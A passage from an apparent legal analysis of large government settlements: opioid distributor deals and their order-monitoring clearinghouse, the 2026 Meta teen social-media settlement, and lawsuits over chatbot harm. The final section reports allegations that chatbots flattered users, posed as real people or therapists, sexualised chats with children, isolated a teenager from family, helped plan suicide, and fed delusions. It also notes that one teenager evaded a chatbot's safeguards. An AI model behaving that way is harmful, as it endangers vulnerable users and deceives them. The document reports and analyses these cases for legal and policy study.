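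A distributor that settled with only the states or only the counties could still be sued by the other group. Polster's adviser Francis McGovern and the law professor William Rubenstein proposed a partial solution, a "negotiation class" of all 34,458 cities and counties in the country. Each had 60 days to leave the class, before anyone knew what the companies would offer. Counties could use a formula to see their shares of any deal. If 75 percent of the voting members in each of six categories approved an offer, it would bind every member that had stayed in.

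Thirty-seven state attorneys general objected because the class would have competed with their own negotiations. Polster approved it anyway in September 2019, and only 556 local governments opted out. A year later the Sixth Circuit struck the class down by two votes to one in *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (2020). The majority held that the federal rule on class actions allows classes for litigation or settlement, but not for negotiation alone. It also worried that members had to commit before knowing the settlement amount. The dissenting judge thought the rule was flexible enough to allow the class and considered it a sensible way to manage an enormous case.

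The two groups also fought over the first trial, which Polster had scheduled for October 2019 with two Ohio counties as plaintiffs. Ohio's attorney general asked the Sixth Circuit to stop it and lost. *Landmark National Opioid Settlements*, by Motley Rice, a law firm on the counties' side, says that a group of attorneys general also tried to prevent the trial with a last-minute global deal. The counties instead settled with the distributors and the manufacturer Teva for $260 million just before the trial.

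After that, neither the states nor the local governments could offer the companies an end to the litigation without the other. A committee of 14 states negotiated alongside lawyers for the local governments, according to NAAG (2021), and they announced agreements with three distributors and Johnson & Johnson in July 2021. Five more companies reached agreements in 2022. The maximum payments below come from National Opioid Settlement (2024), the settlements' official website.

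| Company | Maximum payment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (distributors) | $21 billion | 18 years |
| Johnson & Johnson | $5 billion | up to 9 years |
| Walgreens | $5.52 billion | 15 years |
| CVS | $4.90 billion | 10 years |
| Teva | $3.34 billion | 13 years |
| Walmart | $2.74 billion | up to 6 years |
| Allergan | $2.02 billion | 7 years |

### What a signature is worth

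The distributor agreement set no minimum level of participation. The companies decided "in their sole discretion" whether enough states had joined, and later whether the deal resolved enough of the local suits. They went ahead in February 2022 after more than 7,000 local governments signed. Alabama, Oklahoma, Washington and West Virginia did not join, according to Insurance Journal's *Drug Distributors, J&J Agree to Finalize $26 Billion Opioid Settlement* (2022).

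States had a strong reason to recruit their counties. The agreement, attached to the Wayne County Circuit Court's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal of Settling Distributors with Prejudice* (2022) in Michigan, guarantees a state only 55 percent of its maximum share of the main fund. A state can earn another 40 percent by closing off local lawsuits, either through a law or high-court ruling that bars them or by getting every local government that has sued, and every other large one, to sign the agreement.

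A state that falls short gets part of the 40 percent on a sliding scale. Up to 25 percentage points depend on the local governments that have already sued, and up to 15 depend on those plus other places with more than 30,000 people. The final 5 percent starts in the sixth year and goes to states where no new local suit has gone far past a motion to dismiss.

Take a state with a maximum share of $400 million, and leave aside the first two years, when every state received the 40 percent automatically. The state is sure of $220 million, and it earns the final $20 million if no new suit gets far. Local governments with 96 percent of the relevant population have signed. On the agreement's scales, that earns 60 percent of the $100 million tied to governments that sued and 90 percent of the $60 million tied to the wider group:

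$220m + (0.60 × $100m) + (0.90 × $60m) + $20m = $354 million.

If the remaining 4 percent sign, the state receives the full $400 million, $46 million more than it would without them. Much of the extra money would go to neighbors that have already signed, so those neighbors have a strong reason to press the holdouts.

Legislatures could also end the argument by barring local suits, as Michigan did in 2022 for suits against the distributors. The ban put the attorney general in a much stronger position than a county with its own case. In return, local governments got a guaranteed share of the money. Unless a state and its local governments agree otherwise, 15 percent goes to the state, 15 percent to local governments and 70 percent to a fund for dealing with the epidemic.

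A state could still get more money by holding out. Washington took the distributors to trial in November 2021 and settled the following May for $518 million. Its attorney general said this was $46 million more than the national deal offered. Washington's agreement and the Oklahoma Attorney General's *Distributors Oklahoma Settlement Agreement* (2022) both had the national agreement attached, so even the states that held out ended up working from the same text.

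The negotiators also tried to avoid a repeat of the tobacco spending. At least 85 percent of the distributors' money must go toward treatment, prevention and other responses to the epidemic. But if a state spends too little on these, the companies can seek to cut its payments by at most 5 percent of the shortfall, so a state that fell $100 million short would risk losing $5 million. *Leadership Vacuum* (Pattani 2026) describes loose spending suggestions and state agencies in New York and elsewhere that pass responsibility for oversight to one another.

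### A clearinghouse for pharmacy orders

Johnson & Johnson promised not to sell opioids for ten years, which required little change because it had already stopped in 2020. The distributors' operating rules, set out in *Injunctive Relief* (2022), an exhibit to the agreement, also last ten years but require much more.

The rules address a weakness in how distributors watched for diversion, the leakage of prescription drugs into illegal use. A pharmacy whose patients need 20,000 oxycodone pills a month could buy 20,000 from each of three distributors. Each distributor would see an ordinary customer, and 40,000 pills would be left over for dealers.

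To close this gap, the three distributors must fund a clearinghouse, a database run by an outside vendor. Each distributor reports its shipments and can then see how much a pharmacy has ordered in total, but not how much came from each competitor. State authorities can also search the data. A panel with equal numbers from the states and the distributors oversees the vendor. The distributors pay $7.5 million a year for two years and $3 million a year for the next eight, or $39 million in all, which is less than 0.2 percent of the $21 billion.

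Each distributor must also set a limit (threshold) on how much of each controlled drug a pharmacy can buy. Distributors calculate it mainly with a statistical model based on the pharmacy's size, its past orders and its neighbors' orders. If an order exceeds the threshold, the distributor must block it and report it to the states that want such reports. Sales staff cannot influence the thresholds. Distributors also look for warning signs, such as a pharmacy where five or fewer prescribers account for more than half of the prescriptions for high-risk drugs.

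The companies must hire an independent monitor, who reviews the thresholds and warning signs every year. A distributor may rely on its own measures until the monitor proposes a change. That gives the monitor more influence than the assessor who approved Facebook's privacy program, though the companies still hire their own monitor.

A judge in a single lawsuit could hardly have created this system. A court can order a losing defendant to change its conduct, but it cannot order rivals outside the case to hand over their sales records. If Ohio had beaten McKesson at trial, McKesson would still have seen only its own shipments. Competitors that pooled their customer data on their own would also have risked antitrust trouble. The settlement included all three big distributors and most of the states. The DEA, a federal regulator, already had shipment data from the whole industry and could have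 built something similar, but it had shared only limited information with distributors.

The exhibit also addresses conflicting state demands. Distributors file one standard report of suspicious orders that every participating state accepts. If a state changes its law in a way that conflicts with the exhibit's rules, the parties must discuss the change, and any decision takes into account the burden of inconsistent obligations. Good-faith compliance creates a presumption that a distributor is acting reasonably under the states' existing drug-control laws. This presumption is weaker than a safe harbor but gives more protection than Target or Equifax received.

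As in the tobacco settlement, the signatories wanted to bring in companies that had not signed. The attorneys general promised that if ten or more of them settled with a national pharmacy chain, they would require the chain to join the clearinghouse as a condition of the settlement. They promised only their best efforts to bring in other distributors, and smaller distributors that never settled have no duty to contribute data, so the clearinghouse can still miss some of a pharmacy's orders.

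### Is an oversupply of pills a public nuisance?

The governments relied heavily on public nuisance, whose classic examples are a blocked road and a polluted river. They argued that flooding a town with addictive pills similarly interferes with public health. The theory helps governments because a court can order a defendant to pay for ending the harm, for instance through treatment programs, without the government having to prove what caused each person's addiction.

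Oklahoma took the theory to trial first, and in 2019 a judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million. The Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the decision in November 2021, holding that the state's nuisance law covered crimes and harmful uses of property, not the marketing and sale of a lawful product. The company had no control over its pills after it sold them, and the court feared that manufacturers could face endless liability for products used many years later.

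That same month, a federal jury found that CVS, Walgreens and Walmart had contributed to a public nuisance in two Ohio counties, and Polster later ordered them to pay $650.6 million. In December 2024 the Ohio Supreme Court held that the state's product liability statute had abolished nuisance claims over the sale of products, even when plaintiffs ask only for money to repair the harm. The ruling was narrower than Oklahoma's because it interpreted a statute, which the legislature could change.

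Critics of the public nuisance theory argue that it lets governments avoid the limits of product liability law, such as proof of a defect and deadlines for suing. They also argue that a nuisance must violate a right the public shares, while the interest in not receiving a dangerous prescription is individual. Supporters answer that the distributors controlled the supply while it was causing harm and had a legal duty to stop suspicious orders. Product liability law also gives little help to a county with a full jail and morgue, because the county itself never took the drug. The supporters' argument is stronger against a distributor that ignored its reporting duty than against a manufacturer whose drug passed through several hands. Courts remain divided, and in October 2025 a federal appeals court revived a West Virginia nuisance suit against the distributors. California has since brought a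 nuisance claim against OpenAI over its AI agents.

The Oklahoma ruling came while states and counties were deciding whether to join the distributor settlement, and nearly all of them joined. Doubts about nuisance law probably encouraged them to accept a guaranteed sum. As a result, the distributors must follow the settlement's operating rules even in Ohio, where counties can no longer bring the kind of claim that helped produce those rules.

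### Purdue and the limits of a global release

Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 to try to end the lawsuits against it. Its owners, members of the Sackler family, had taken about $11 billion out of the company. They did not file for bankruptcy themselves, but they offered up to $6 billion toward a settlement if the court ended all civil opioid suits against them, including suits by people who had never agreed to the settlement.

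The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this arrangement five to four in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024). Bankruptcy law can cancel the debts of a company that opens its finances to the court. The majority held that it does not let a judge give other people the same protection if those suing them object. The dissenters warned that victims could end up with nothing if the deal collapsed.

A bankruptcy judge approved a new version of the deal in November 2025. The Sacklers are to pay up to $6.5 billion and the company about $900 million, and only claimants who agree give up their claims against the family. National Opioid Settlement's *Governmental Entity Shareholder Direct Settlement Agreement* (2025) puts the governments' releases in a separate contract with the Sacklers that does not include Purdue. The version published by National Opioid Settlement (2026) again divides the money into base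 and incentive payments. Once the family could not force everyone to release their claims, it had to pay for consent, as the distributors had.

Even the largest settlements left many claims open. The distributor agreement does not cover private individuals, and the national settlements also excluded tribes, private hospitals and insurers. Tribes negotiated a separate $590 million from the distributors and Johnson & Johnson, according to PBS News' *Johnson & Johnson, distributors finalize $26B opioid settlement*. Union health funds have since sought approval for $180 million in settlements with three pharmacy chains and three drug companies (Law360's *Union Funds Seek Final OK For $180M In Opioid Deals*).

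Attorneys general cannot release federal claims either. In October 2026, four years after its deal with the states, CVS agreed to pay the Justice Department $315 million over its opioid prescriptions (PBS News' *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case*, 2026). Polster's court still has hundreds of cases against pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run drug coverage for insurers and employers. These companies complain that Polster is forcing them to settle for enormous sums or litigate for years (Law360's *PBMs Hammer Opioid Judge In Last-Ditch Gambit At 6th Circ*).

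### Fewer pills, and patients turned away

Most of the fall in opioid prescribing came before the settlements, so it is difficult to credit them with it. According to federal figures, pharmacies dispensed about 81 opioid prescriptions per 100 Americans in 2012 and 43 in 2020. The distributors' rules took effect in 2022. By then illegally made fentanyl caused most overdose deaths, and limits on pharmacy orders do not apply to it. Overdose deaths fell sharply in 2024, but treatment, the overdose-reversal drug naloxone and changes in the illegal supply may all have contributed.

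The clearest sign that the rules changed something is a March 2023 New York Times report that distributors' limits were leaving pharmacies unable to fill legitimate prescriptions, including for Adderall, which treats attention disorders, and the anxiety drug Xanax. The lawsuits were about opioids, but the limits apply to all controlled substances. A national Adderall shortage was under way at the time, and distributors had used order limits before the settlement, so the new rules were probably not the only cause.

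The rules do make such refusals more likely. Distributors risk breaching the agreement if they ship a suspicious order, but lose only a sale if they refuse a legitimate one. They also may not tell a pharmacy its threshold or warn it when it is close, because a dishonest pharmacist could then stay just under the limit. As a result, honest pharmacists don't find out they have reached it until a delivery fails to arrive. Pharmacies that serve cancer or addiction patients are especially likely to have orders refused, since they order far more of these drugs than their neighbors do. The list of high-risk products even includes one form of buprenorphine, an addiction treatment.

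Better data could reduce these mistakes. The clearinghouse is supposed to collect prescription records from pharmacies, which would help a distributor distinguish a pharmacy next to a cancer clinic from one that supplies dealers. But the panel may drop that plan if it considers it inadvisable, and under the agreement some pharmacies are expected not to take part.

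## The 2026 settlement between Meta and the states

The three opioid distributors negotiated together, so one settlement could commit them all to the same database. In August 2026 the states settled with only one social media company, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The settlement includes clauses meant to bring three rivals, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, under the same rules later.

The case grew partly out of internal Meta studies of how Instagram affected teenagers, which former employee Frances Haugen released in 2021. A group of attorneys general began an investigation that November. In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta together in federal court in California. They alleged that the company had violated their UDAP statutes by designing its apps to keep young people hooked and misleading the public about the dangers. They also alleged that Meta had collected data from children under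 13 in violation of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law that AGs can enforce alongside the FTC. Meta disputed the claims and maintained that it had acted lawfully, according to the parties' *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026).

The suit went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, who was already overseeing multidistrict litigation by families and school districts against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube. The companies relied heavily on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. In 2024 the judge ruled that it blocked part of the states' case but let the rest proceed.

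### A week into trial

Other plaintiffs reached juries first. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded one person $6 million against Meta and YouTube, while Snap and TikTok settled before that trial, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. The award was small for companies of that size, but the trial was a test case for many similar claims. In May, Snap, YouTube and TikTok settled with the schools of Breathitt County, Kentucky, whose lawsuit was due to be the first by a school district to reach a federal trial. Meta also settled before the June trial date. The Next Web's *Snap, YouTube, and TikTok settle school addiction lawsuit* cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of $400 billion in theoretical liability.

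New Mexico had sued Meta on its own, and in August it won a judgment of nearly $1 billion, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. The multistate trial opened in Oakland on August 18 with 29 states as plaintiffs. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey represented the group, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). After more than two years of negotiations, the parties announced a deal on August 26. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, never had to testify. Jackson's *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (2026) describes the reaction.

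The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. Many of them had not taken part in the trial. Texas settled separately on the same day for more than $1 billion, which leaves Florida and New Mexico as the only states without an agreement. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the maximum at $17.1 billion for the multistate deal and roughly $18 billion with Texas included.

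About $12 billion of the multistate money is guaranteed and spread over ten years. The other $5 billion depends on what Meta's rivals do. *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice* (Swift and Dinzeo, 2026) describes the deal as more than three times the size of any earlier regulatory settlement in the technology industry. But the guaranteed part averages $1.2 billion a year, or about 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of roughly $200 billion.

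The settlement's maximum is about $60 per resident of the participating states. New Mexico's judgment, if it survives any appeal, is worth more than $400 for each of its 2.1 million residents. Like Washington in the opioid cases, New Mexico seems to have gained from going to trial alone, though it risked losing.

### Entered the same day

Judge Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment on August 26, within hours of receiving it. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the judgment took effect the next day and gave Meta six months to make the product changes. The deadline therefore falls in late February 2027, and nobody can yet measure the effects of the new limits.

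The judge could enter the judgment only if she found it "fair, reasonable and equitable" and consistent with the law and public policy, and if its terms fell within the general scope of the case. The joint motion cites a precedent under which a court presumes a consent decree is valid if the two sides bargained at arm's length. These requirements are much easier to meet than the burden of proving a claim at trial, and both parties asked her to approve the judgment. Under a 1986 Supreme Court ruling, a consent decree may give plaintiffs more than a judge could have ordered after a trial.

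Because the 29 plaintiff states sued in one federal court, a single judge can interpret the terms for all of them. That should avoid conflicting rulings like those over the tobacco settlement.

### What changes for teenagers

The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms, which apply to users under 18:

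| | Rule |
|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours, unless a parent lifts it |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts it |
| Notifications | Off by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. between August 15 and June 15 |
| Likes | Meta may not display the number of likes or reactions |
| Image filters | No filters that imitate cosmetic procedures |
| Feed | Teenagers may choose a feed that is not personalized |
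| Reports of harmful content | Meta must answer 90 percent within six hours |

Meta must also keep and improve its existing content protections for teenagers, give parents better supervision tools, and stop making deceptive statements about safety.

These rules are far more exact than a duty to run a "reasonable" program. A judge deciding whether Meta was in contempt could check whether the app locked at midnight, without the conflicting expert testimony that worried the court in LabMD. The school-hours rule is weaker than it may sound, because it silences notifications during lessons but does not lock the app, so a student can still use up the two hours in class.

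The defaults are probably the strongest part of the settlement. Teenagers can't switch off the daily limit themselves, and many parents will never change it. But teenagers have to ask for the non-personalized feed, and most will not. New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 is stricter and requires a parent's consent before a platform can show a minor an algorithmic feed. Meta therefore still faces different state rules for the feature that matters most to its business.

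How much the daily limit affects Meta depends on how long teenagers use its apps. A 2023 Gallup survey found that American teenagers averaged 1.9 hours a day on YouTube, 1.5 on TikTok and 0.9 on Instagram. A two-hour limit would not restrict the average Instagram user, but it would restrict the heavy users the states were most worried about. The same limit would affect YouTube and TikTok considerably more.

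### Finding out who is a teenager

All of this depends on Meta knowing its users' ages. Many children give a false birth date, so the company must use age assurance, methods that estimate or check a person's age. It must identify teenagers who claim to be adults and remove children under 13.

Detecting young children requires data about them, which COPPA restricts companies from collecting or using without a parent's consent. The AGs therefore released specified claims under COPPA and similar state laws over the data Meta needs for detection. Meta's promise to build the detection model depends on that release, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta Settlement Built an Age Assurance Architecture*. With some exceptions, Meta may keep the data only long enough to determine the user's age.

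The release gives rivals a reason to sign their own agreements, because a company that voluntarily copied Meta's age checks would have no such protection from the states. Meta's protection is incomplete, because AGs cannot give up the FTC's right to enforce COPPA.

An age-check system that looks for teenagers has to assess adults too. Critics worry that this will reduce the privacy and anonymity of users who have done nothing wrong.

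### An auditor whose findings parents may not see

An independent auditor with broad access to Meta's information will check whether the company complies. The auditor reports regularly and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. If Meta falls short, the judgment provides for correction plans. The auditor's job is more concrete than that of Facebook's earlier privacy assessor, because the auditor can test, for example, whether a 15-year-old's account locks after two hours.

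Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who has testified in the Senate about harm to teenagers, thinks the audits will still fall short. In Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, he objects that the public is unlikely to see the underlying data. He would also have required results, such as a drop in the number of teenagers whom strangers contact, measured by someone other than Meta. The settlement mostly requires features, so Meta could comply by building each one as promised, even if it found that teenagers were no better off.

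EPIC notes that the audits also last only five years, although Meta's obligations run for ten. In the last five years, the states will have to find violations by other means. The obligations then end, whereas the tobacco marketing rules are permanent.

### Paying the states to bring in the competition

Teenagers who reach their time limit on Instagram can open TikTok, which hurts Meta and weakens the case for limiting Instagram. Meta made this argument in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), where it called the terms a "new industry standard" and urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar point at his press conference, saying the states would not be satisfied until they had dealt with the whole industry (OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026)).

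The settlement includes clauses on "Industry-Wide Adoption." The judgment names Snap, TikTok and YouTube as "Core Industry Members," according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's alert *Meta's Historic Settlement with State Attorneys General*. If they become bound by equivalent obligations, a second phase begins in which Meta's daily limit for teenagers drops from two hours to one, the night block lengthens to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and the states receive more money.

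Meta (2026) explained the payments to its investors, with totals that seem to include Texas. About $12.7 billion is due in any event. Another $5.3 billion is released only if YouTube and TikTok introduce a one-hour daily limit, a night mode and age checks, and each also pays an amount matching the $5.3 billion. Half of Meta's remaining money is tied to YouTube's payment and half to TikTok's. If both companies paid in full, the states would collect

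$5.3bn (YouTube) + $5.3bn (TikTok) + $5.3bn (Meta) = $15.9 billion.

In effect, Meta adds 50 cents to each dollar that the states get from its two largest competitors for teenagers' time, once those competitors accept the same restrictions. Snap does not have to match the payment, apparently because that condition covers only core members with annual profits above $10 billion, and Snap has never made a full-year profit.

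The tobacco settlement pursued a similar aim by threatening to cut states' payments, while the Meta settlement offers a reward and doesn't require any legislature to act. But the states need a way to make Meta's rivals agree. Many states have sued TikTok, so it has reason to negotiate. They have fewer cases against Snap and fewer still against YouTube, which would lose the most from a one-hour limit.

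The clause is also demanding because a single company that refuses can keep the second phase from starting. Qualifying new entrants count too, so a successful new app could make the condition harder to meet.

### If another state gets a better deal

The settlement protects the states that signed first with a parity clause, a form of most-favored-nation clause. If a state that settles later gets more money per person, Meta must pay the participating states the difference, up to a cap. Suppose that they have 270 million residents between them, and that a later state gets $10 more per person than they did. Meta would owe

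$10 × 270 million = $2.7 billion

before the cap.

This makes it very expensive for Meta to pay a holdout more than the standard rate. An extra $10 per person for Florida, which has about 23 million people, would cost Meta $230 million there and $2.7 billion elsewhere, so each extra dollar for Florida would cost almost $13 in total. For New Mexico, the figure would be about $130. The cap weakens this effect for a very large settlement, because once the extra payments elsewhere reach the cap, they stop growing even if the holdout gets more. Below the cap, Meta has a strong incentive to offer latecomers the standard rate, and a state that wants more will probably have to win it in court.

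Meta also has a most-favored-nation clause, which protects it if the states give a competitor easier terms. This should make the AGs reluctant to compromise, since they might have to offer Meta any concession they make to TikTok. But if they do compromise, the clause could lower the protections for teenagers at both companies to whatever level the most stubborn rival would accept.

### Limits on how far the terms reach

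Other clauses work against a common rule. As in the Equifax decree, the parties agreed that the terms do not establish a standard of care. A parent who sues Meta for negligence therefore cannot point to the two-hour limit as proof of what a reasonable company does. Federal evidence rules would usually bar that argument anyway, because a plaintiff may not use a defendant's later safety improvements to prove earlier negligence. But most courts do not apply that rule to improvements by anyone else, so a plaintiff suing Snap could still try to tell jurors that Instagram locks at midnight and Snapchat does not.

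Only the governments that signed can enforce the judgment. If the night block fails on a child's phone, the parents cannot ask the judge to hold Meta in contempt, but they can complain to their attorney general, who decides whether the problem is worth a dispute with Meta.

The settlement does not end the private lawsuits. Hundreds of school districts and individuals still have cases before Gonzalez Rogers against Meta, Snap, YouTube and TikTok. The next test trial is due in February 2027, around the time Meta's product changes are due. A verdict could push the companies further than the states did, or in a different direction. Lowenstein Sandler's alert describes enforcement as still fragmented and cites New Mexico's separate judgment as an example.

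The definition of a new competitor leaves out AI chatbots. This makes industry-wide adoption easier to reach, because the states do not have to sign up every chatbot company before Meta's second phase begins. It also lets a teenager who runs out of time on Instagram move to a chatbot that none of these rules covers. The states and private plaintiffs have had to pursue chatbot companies in separate suits, using much the same legal theory.

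### A bounty on rivals

Some child-safety advocates welcomed the deal. Holly Grosshans, a lawyer at Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, told Jackson that it was imperfect but included many of the protections her organization had sought around the country. EPIC considered it an improvement, but one that left the data practices behind the harm untouched. Swift and Dinzeo similarly observe that Meta's core recommendation business remains largely intact.

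Other critics object to how the states obtained the terms. Clay Calvert, a First Amendment scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, collects their arguments in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. One is that the government could never have imposed some of these changes by statute, because limits on when and how long people may use a platform raise free speech problems. Courts have blocked several state laws that require age checks or parental consent for social media. NetChoice, a trade group whose members have included Meta and Google, brought many of those cases.

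Meta is a private company and may limit its own service. It also had experienced lawyers and could have continued the trial. But its agreement cannot resolve the constitutional questions for teenagers, who have speech rights of their own, or for competitors. YouTube could refuse the terms, go to court and raise every constitutional argument that Meta gave up. The settlement will therefore serve as a template only if rivals would rather accept similar terms than challenge them in court.

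Calvert also reports the charge that the deal is "regulatory capture via litigation." Daphne Keller, a legal scholar who studies platform regulation, makes the argument in more detail in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (2026). She describes the contingent money as a bounty that a company pays state officials for imposing specific rules on its competitors, and says she found no precedent for it.

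The states already wanted to pursue the rest of the industry, so the bounty probably did little to change their choice of targets. The bigger concern is that it favors one set of remedies. A one-hour daily limit may suit Instagram better than YouTube, where teenagers also watch lessons and full-length programs. An attorney general who thought YouTube needed a different remedy, such as changes to its recommendations, would risk losing a share of $5.3 billion by asking for it. Meta helped write a standard that its rivals must adopt for the states to be paid in full, and the Gallup figures suggest that the standard would hurt those rivals more than it hurts Meta.

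Congress could replace these standards with a federal statute. Law360's *Meta's $17B Child Safety Deal Puts Heat On Congress To Act* reports that the settlement adds to the pressure on Congress to pass one, because it requires many of the same safeguards as a growing number of state laws, most of which companies are contesting.

### TikTok's deal with Alabama

Legal experts interviewed for *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice* (Bell, 2026) said the deal would put the other platforms under pressure. Two days after the announcement, none of the three had said whether it would make similar changes, according to *TikTok, YouTube, Snap hold key to ultimate success of US states' deal* (Swift, 2026).

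About a month later, TikTok settled with one state, Alabama. According to Keller, TikTok's product concessions resemble Meta's and in places use identical wording. Alabama gets $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. The opioid settlements had rewarded states for getting their own cities and counties to sign. The TikTok agreement applies the same idea to other states, over which Alabama has no authority.

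The up-front sum is about $22 per resident of Alabama. If TikTok paid every state at that rate, the total would exceed $7 billion, more than the $5.3 billion it would have to pay to help release Meta's money. TikTok may have paid Alabama extra for being first, and later states may get less. A national deal still looks affordable for TikTok, so the one-hour limit may be a bigger obstacle than the money.

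Keller's comparison shows that the teen safety terms differ between the two settlements despite the shared wording. She also complains that TikTok's settlement received little attention, partly because the parties filed it late on a Friday afternoon and the official copy could not be searched. These details matter to other attorneys general who must decide whether to accept TikTok's terms. If many did, TikTok would have its own national standard, similar but not identical to Meta's. Meta might then ask for TikTok's terms under its most-favored-nation clause, or argue that industry-wide adoption had not happened and keep the contingent money.

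No deal with YouTube or Snap on similar terms had become public by early December 2026. Texas, which is outside the multistate agreement, was due to take TikTok to trial in the fall.

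## Lawsuits and state actions over chatbot harm to users

The Meta settlement does not cover AI chatbots, and no comparable deal exists for them. Families began suing chatbot companies in 2024, attorneys general followed with letters and then lawsuits, and several legislatures have passed laws. The families and attorneys general make many of the same claims. They allege that chatbots flatter users, pose as real people or qualified therapists, start sexual conversations with children, and keep talking when a user mentions suicide instead of directing them to help.

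### Garcia and the suits that followed

Character.AI lets people talk with chatbots that play characters, many of them made by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy, began using it shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023 and became attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in federal court. The founders had worked on an earlier chatbot at Google, which had since licensed Character.AI's technology and hired them back.

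In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, including claims for negligence, a defective product, failure to warn and deceptive practices. She dismissed only the claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. Google stayed in the case partly because its employees had warned in 2021 that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words, as the law professor Eric Goldman recounts in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether anyone was liable.

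The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his death. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had evaded its safeguards. Dozens of private suits against the company have followed.

Many of the later lawsuits are over harm to adults. In July 2026 a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. A widow is suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan. Parental controls would not have helped in either case.

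### Speech, products and causation

Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, argued that the First Amendment bars suits like Garcia's, just as it has barred suits that blamed films, songs and video games for deaths. The company relied on its users' right to receive speech, so it did not have to say who the speaker was. Judge Conway agreed that it could invoke its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that a chatbot's output is speech.

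Goldman considers this plainly wrong because stringing words together is speech. He thinks the real question is who is speaking. He is probably right that courts will eventually give chatbot text some protection. That would make the suits harder to win but would not end them, because plaintiffs also challenge how the companies built their products.

Product liability law lets a person injured by a defective product recover damages without proving that the maker was careless, but courts generally do not treat ideas and words as products. Judge Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app," according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Goldman objects that nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what it says.

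That is true of some alleged defects. A missing age check or parental control is easy to describe without quoting the chatbot. But a character that insists it is a real person is objectionable because of its words, and this complaint is central to Garcia's case. The judge's distinction therefore works better for precautions added around a model than for changes to the model itself.

Goldman also argued that the lack of an age check cannot make an app defective, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require one. A month after Judge Conway's ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. The decision weakens his argument but does not settle the question for chatbots, because it concerned sexual material.

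Companies also dispute causation, since people in crisis may seek out a chatbot because they are already in crisis. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that came to

0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people a week.

Both plaintiffs and defendants can use the figure. Some of those people would die by suicide whatever ChatGPT told them, so a death after a conversation is weak evidence by itself that the chatbot caused it. But a company that can count a million such conversations a week will struggle to argue that it could not foresee the danger.

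Causation is even harder to prove when the victim never used the chatbot. In the Florida State case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow replies that free speech does not protect the company's conduct.

### What the January 2026 settlements keep private

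Garcia's case was due for trial in November 2026 and would have been the first in which a jury judged these claims against Character.AI. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle it, along with suits by families in Texas, Colorado and New York. The companies did not disclose the terms.

A rival deciding how much to spend on a crisis filter, or an insurer pricing a policy, therefore cannot tell whether Character.AI paid $1 million or $50 million over a teenager's death. The public also cannot tell whether the company promised to change its product. If it did, only the families can enforce the promise.

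The settlements also end the exchange of evidence. The tobacco companies, by contrast, had to post their internal documents online, where researchers still use them. Any evidence Character.AI and Google gave Garcia's lawyers will probably stay private, except where it appeared in court filings. Florida law voids parts of a settlement that conceal a public hazard, but someone would have to go to court to invoke it, and a judge would have to decide whether a chatbot counts as one.

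*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, points out that a company that loses a motion to dismiss in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately. The settlement removed the usual later chance to appeal, so Judge Conway's order remains one trial judge's provisional view, which other judges may follow or ignore.

The families had good reasons to settle. They avoided years of appeals and a trial about their children's deaths, and the company would be bankrupt by October. Their agreements don't bind the states, so an attorney general can still subpoena the same documents. Kentucky sued Character.AI within days of the news.

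### From letters to lawsuits

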